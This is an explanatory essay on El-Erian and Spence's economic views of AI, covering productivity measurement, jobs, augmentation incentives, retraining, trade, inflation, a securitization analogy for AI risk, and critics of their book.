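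He is probably right that statistics will miss some of the gains. Iscenko and colleagues found that 86 percent of conversations with Google's AI took place outside work, and they estimate that saving Americans half an hour a week at home would be worth about $100 billion a year. None of that time would count in GDP. Turner made the same point in 2025 and concluded that hopes of faster measured growth were "probably a delusion".

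This weakens the argument about debt. Governments pay interest out of taxes on incomes and spending. A patient who gets a better diagnosis at the same price is better off but pays no more tax, and a doctor who takes the time saved as leisure may pay less. Unmeasured gains also don't raise the GDP against which lenders judge a country's debt. AI could still help if it let governments provide the same services for less money, but that saving would appear in their budgets, so it would not be an unmeasured gain.

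The argument about growth holds up better, because people can live longer or save time even if nobody counts it, but it becomes harder to test. Spence's 2024 essay predicted meaningful effects on labour productivity, which official agencies publish every quarter. If that number is still weak in 2030, his later view would let him say that AI had worked anyway. Evidence from particular services, such as hospital waiting times or the cost of building a house, would then be a better test than GDP.

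## The policies they urged and the objections to them

El-Erian and Spence don't expect markets alone to spread AI's benefits. Spence has written most about jobs and access to the technology, and El-Erian about inflation and employers' incentives. Their proposals for trade come from the book.

### Getting AI into use

In *AI and the Productivity Imperative*, an August 2023 column, Spence urged regulators to ensure affordable access to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because few companies have the computing power to train them. He also wanted data rules that balance security with openness. A total ban on reusing patient records, for example, would protect privacy but stop a hospital from testing a diagnostic tool. Finally, he asked governments to invest in a cloud-computing system on which researchers could train and test new models.

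The worry about access has eased, and by July 2025 Spence himself was pointing to falling costs and open-source tools. Computing power for research remains a problem because, as Spence wrote in 2024, the most powerful systems belong largely to private firms in the United States and China. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which offers academics computing time, data and models. The idea of giving academics these resources predates Spence's column, since Congress ordered a plan for the program in a 2020 law.

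But more computing for universities does little for sectors like construction, where Spence saw the biggest gap. His 2024 proposals fit that problem better. He wanted help for small firms and slow-moving sectors, stronger competition policy and retraining, but he didn't want governments to pick national champions. He thought such policies were weak compared with the effort going into AI's risks.

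Some governments have since made the spread of AI an explicit goal. Tan reports in *AI's impact on jobs won't be clear-cut, says Nobel laureate Michael Spence* that Spence, at a forum in May 2026, pointed to Singapore's new National AI Council and to China's latest five-year plan, which aims to bring AI into the wider economy. He thought stating the intention mattered "even if we don't know how to do it yet". El-Erian has praised the United Arab Emirates for its policy of giving every citizen access to AI. These examples don't yet show that governments can get people to use AI deeply. Many Americans already have access, but most still use it for only a small part of their work.

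### Why productivity gains may not reach workers

In his July 2025 column, which Basis Point Insight ran as *Can AI Deliver Broad-Based Prosperity?*, Spence assumes that AI will raise productivity and asks who will benefit. He says that depends on what developers build and what happens in the job market.

Suppose AI lets an accounting firm's staff do 25 percent more work per hour. If wages are the firm's only cost and competition makes it pass on the whole saving, its price falls by 20 percent. The effect on jobs then depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how much more customers buy when the price falls. If the elasticity is a constant *e*, then:

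jobs afterwards ÷ jobs before = 1.25^(*e* − 1)

| Customers' response | Change in output | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of 0.5 | +12% | −11% |
| Elasticity of 1 | +25% | 0 |
| Elasticity of 1.5 | +40% | +12% |
| No response, because the firm keeps the saving and the price stays the same | 0 | −20% |

Spence told the 2026 forum that people who hear of a productivity surge in software automatically predict fewer software engineers, because they assume output stays constant. The table shows why that can be wrong. It also shows why competition matters for jobs, since customers can't respond to lower prices unless firms actually cut them.

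Even if other sectors add as many jobs as the shrinking ones lose, workers have to move between them. Spence recalls that automation and offshoring pushed many middle-class Americans out of routine jobs and into work that was often less productive and worse paid. If many people move at once, the supply of workers can temporarily exceed demand, which weakens the bargaining power of even those who keep their jobs. He also fears that if AI mainly helps the tradable sectors, workers in the non-tradable ones will fall further behind.

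Recent American figures fit this pattern in one respect, because pay has lagged well behind productivity. In an early 2026 column, *Mohamed El-Erian thinks that last year's economic tailwinds will give way*, El-Erian warned that growth was separating from job creation. But he also said AI adoption was at a very early stage, which makes it hard to blame AI for much of the change.

The evidence on white-collar hiring is hard to interpret. Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, said at a conference held by Stanford's economic policy institute that the job market wasn't collapsing (SIEPR, 2026). But a bank that stops recruiting graduates while its older staff retire can shrink without laying anyone off, so low layoff figures don't show whether hiring has held up.

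Employers' statements are no better a guide. Tan reports that Bill Winters, head of the bank Standard Chartered, apologised after saying that AI would replace "lower-value human capital". His remark shows what one large employer intended, but companies can also say AI caused cuts they would have made anyway. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* cautions that any finding from current data is a weak signal about the future.

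### Steering AI towards augmentation

Spence thinks the way developers measure progress pushes them towards automation. On the Washington AI Network podcast, he described what Brynjolfsson calls the "Turing Trap". Developers compare a system with people, and once the system does better, using it instead of people seems natural.

"Centaur evaluations", which Spence takes from Andreas Haupt and Brynjolfsson, would test people and AI working together. In a hypothetical example, system A reads 92 percent of medical scans correctly and system B reads 88 percent. A doesn't flag uncertain readings, so a doctor using it catches few of its mistakes, and together they get 93 percent right. B flags its uncertain readings for the doctor to recheck, and together they get 96 percent right. B would therefore win a centaur evaluation despite losing a normal test, so developers who compete on centaur evaluations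 have a reason to build tools that help doctors.

The doctor could still lose the job. If a later system reads 99 percent of scans correctly on its own, a centaur evaluation may show that the doctor adds nothing. Spence argued in 2023 that AI made too many mistakes for prudent users to leave people out any time soon, but that argument gets weaker as the systems improve.

Spence also wants public research funding to favour collaboration between people and machines, and incentives for private developers to do the same. He sees a good sign in competitions run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which people and robots work together. El-Erian puts more weight on employers. He told Fortune (2025) that companies see AI mainly as a "cost minimizer", when its greater value is in making workers more productive. In his 2026 column *Mohamed El-Erian argues that in a world of frequent and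 violent shocks*, he calls for tax systems that favour augmentation but doesn't give a rate or a rule.

A tax rule would need to distinguish automation from collaboration, and Spence's example shows how hard that is. He told the podcast that AI automates a doctor's task if the task is to write the first draft of a report, but is a collaborator if the task is to produce the final report. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson avoid this problem by looking at the effect on workers. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026) quotes their definition of pro-worker tools as "technologies that make human skills and expertise more valuable".

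By that definition, even Spence's favourite evidence is ambiguous. In the customer-service study, AI raised productivity by 14 percent on average. It made beginners more useful to their employer, but it may have made their older colleagues' experience less scarce and so less valuable.

AEI's *The Mirage of Pro-Worker AI via Public Policy* raises a more basic objection. Governments tax pollution because polluters don't pay for the damage they cause, but the market failure in AI is much less obvious. Officials also know less than firms about which technologies will turn out well.

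One possible answer is that the tax system already favours software. An American employer pays payroll tax of 7.65 percent on most wages, so a worker paid $50,000 costs $53,825. An AI system that does the same job for $52,000 saves the firm money even though it costs more than the worker's pay. Officials could remove that bias without judging which AI tools are good, but the bias would justify only a modest change.

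El-Erian's proposal to start with health and education avoids much of the difficulty. Governments already pay for many hospitals and schools, so they can decide to use the time AI saves to shorten waiting lists rather than to employ fewer nurses.

### Retraining and public building

Both men want retraining and support for people who change jobs, and Spence says AI can help teach new skills. Choosing which skills to teach is hard. Spence said in 2026 that AI sometimes removes jobs that need great expertise and sometimes jobs that need little, and that nobody knows whether there will be enough work. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that three-fifths of jobs in 2018 were in occupations that had appeared since 1940. That is encouraging over a lifetime, but it doesn't help a 50-year-old bookkeeper choose what to study.

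El-Erian hasn't endorsed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Asked about it in One Decision's *Will AI Upend The Global Economy?* (2025), he said it was time to discuss the idea but doubted that AI had to cause mass job losses. He also warned that people won't work if they are better off not working.

Spence's other protection is for governments to create jobs directly, as they did after the Great Depression. America needs better infrastructure anyway, and building it would employ people while AI disrupts other work. If each job cost $150,000 a year in pay and materials, a million jobs would cost $150 billion, or about half a percent of GDP.

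This proposal is hard to reconcile with his view that the economy is short of workers. He has named construction among the sectors with labour shortages, so a building program could mostly raise prices. Many of the people AI displaces will also be office workers who can't quickly become electricians. The proposal works best if governments prepare projects now and start them when unemployment rises. Unlike most emergency spending, it would leave behind ports and power lines that increase what the economy can produce.

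### Trade and inflation while supply adjusts

The book proposes "globalization-lite" in response to deglobalization. On the McKinsey Global Institute podcast, El-Erian placed it between the old push for ever-closer integration and complete fragmentation. Countries would protect a limited set of strategic goods and keep trading the rest under common rules. He recalled Spence telling him that "you cannot solve a cooperative game uncooperatively". If one country taxes foreign steel, its steelmakers may gain, but if every country does, steel users everywhere pay more.

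El-Erian and Spence therefore want a reformed World Trade Organization, which they call WTO 2.0, and international institutions that give countries such as China a voice that matches their economic size. Spence admitted on the podcast that they had no complete blueprint.

AI makes it harder to decide which goods count as strategic. In *A Plan to Fix a Fractured World*, a 2023 interview from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Spence noted that new American limits on investment in China covered AI, and that "AI is everywhere". A restriction on AI could therefore affect almost any industry.

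Governments have mostly moved the other way since the book came out. The United States has raised tariffs and boycotted the 2025 G20 summit in South Africa. El-Erian wrote soon after the boycott that the multilateral era was over, "at least for now". Later in 2026, he still urged a managed version of globalization-lite.

His proposal to accept 3 percent inflation follows from the supply argument. In an economy whose output can grow by only 1 percent a year, 3 percent inflation would let total spending grow by about 4 percent, instead of the 3 percent that a 2 percent inflation target allows, which puts less pressure on borrowers and investment. He told the podcast that New Zealand's central bank picked the 2 percent target "out of the air" in the early 1990s and that others copied it.

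El-Erian doesn't want central banks to announce a higher inflation target after missing the old one for years. He expected them to tolerate inflation of "2-something" for a while, and compared this to telling children in a car that they are almost there. This plan risks damaging central banks' credibility, which he cares about a great deal. He objected to the word "transitory" because it ignored changes in behaviour, but people could also change their behaviour if they noticed that "almost there" had lasted for years. The Federal Reserve, which raised interest rates in September 2026, isn't openly following his advice.

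### The securitization comparison and AI safety

El-Erian draws his main warning about AI from the history of finance. Securitization bundles loans, such as mortgages, into securities that investors can buy. It spreads risk and lets banks lend more. But banks that sold their loans had less reason to check whether borrowers could repay, and the resulting bad mortgages helped cause the 2008 crisis.

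*How could AI impact the global economy?*, the machine-generated write-up of the Google talk, only paraphrases this comparison, so El-Erian may have put it differently. He is quoted making the underlying argument in two interviews, though neither mentions securitization. In a 2023 interview quoted by Tayeb, in *Top economist Mohamed El-Erian is excited about AI*, he said that AI lowers a barrier to entry and so "people overproduce it and overconsume it". A year earlier he said much the same about cryptocurrency and named the steam engine and fibre optics as earlier cases, according to Lodewick (2022), in *'Crypto is going through what most innovations go through'*.

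The comparison is useful where AI makes something easier to produce than to check. A company can generate code faster than its engineers can review it, much as banks made loans faster than investors could examine them. It is less useful for predicting a crash. Mortgage losses spread because banks had borrowed heavily against the same kinds of assets, and a faulty AI report doesn't usually spread losses that way. The comparison would be closer if many firms relied on the same faulty model.

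Financial excess is a separate danger. El-Erian told One Decision that he and Spence call the AI boom a "rational bubble", meaning that investors are putting in too much money but the technology's total payoff may still be very large. Spence said in 2026 that there was "almost for sure" overinvestment, because no technology company wants to come third.

El-Erian wants more attention to bad actors, common international standards and closer work between governments and AI firms. In his September 2026 column, titled *Mohamed El-Erian finds that while diffusion of AI has been very broad*, he cited as an example a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a private body with powers delegated by government, like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American brokers. Such a body could draw on experts whom governments struggle to hire. But securitization also shows the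 risk of relying on private watchdogs. Before 2008, credit-rating agencies gave top marks to many bad mortgage securities while being paid by the banks that sold them.

Neither man says much about AI safety beyond economics and misuse. In his September column, El-Erian calls extinction risk "obviously important" in a parenthesis, then turns to nearer problems such as electricity prices. In 2023 Spence mentioned that Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, saw an existential risk, but didn't assess that view. Spence accepted the need for protection and argued that governments should also pursue the economic benefits. Both men's plans for growth therefore rely on AI staying under human control, but neither explains how it will.

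### The book's critics

In *Book Review—Permacrisis* (2024), Steven Kamin, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, calls the book's vision of well-informed, cooperative leaders "impossibly ambitious" and says that readers will be little wiser about how to fix the world. He also doubts that weak growth counts as a permacrisis, since whether global growth is falling depends on the years one compares. Sheng, a former central banker, is more favorable in *Globalisation lite*, where he calls the authors practical and credits them with going beyond diagnosis.

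Events have supported Kamin on international cooperation. His criticism applies less to the proposals for AI, because a single country can pay for research computing, retrain its workers or build infrastructure without waiting for a reformed WTO.

Danny Dorling, a geographer at Oxford, objects to the goal of growth itself. Dorling (2023) argues that the book treats growth as progress when much of it is waste, and that its remedies would entrench inequality. He credits universities and publicly funded research for the tablet computers and medicines that the book attributes to growth. He is especially scornful of a passage that praises Costco for keeping its hot dog at $1.50, because the low price is meant to get customers to buy other things.

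El-Erian had presented the book as a plan "for the benefit of the many and not the few", but that doesn't answer Dorling's objection. A better reply is that ageing countries need more output to care for the old without making everyone else poorer. Spence also wants governments to pay for public research, so he agrees with Dorling on that subject more than the review suggests.

Dorling's case is stronger on distribution. Spence told the podcast that he didn't think there was "a complete answer" to making growth inclusive. His best example was India's digital payment system, which sends government money straight to poor households. Under the old system, he said, 40 or 50 percent of the money disappeared on the way. The new system is an improvement, but it came from a public decision about who should get money, and faster growth alone wouldn't have produced it.

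Gardels accepts the book's optimistic view of AI but wants to spread ownership as well as work. Under his "universal basic capital", people would have savings accounts invested in a wide range of technology companies, so they would gain even if AI replaced them. He would also tax services to pay for training, and cites an estimate that a 1 percent sales tax on services between businesses would raise $7 billion for California State University.

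El-Erian and Spence's best answer is that augmentation would spread the gains through wages, which most households live on. If employers choose automation instead, Gardels has the stronger case, but his accounts would have to be large. At a payout of 4 percent a year, a person needs $250,000 in shares to receive $10,000 a year. An American tax law of July 2025 created similar but much smaller stock-market accounts, with a federal deposit of $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028. If shares return 5 percent a year after inflation, that deposit will be worth about $2,400 when the child turns 18.
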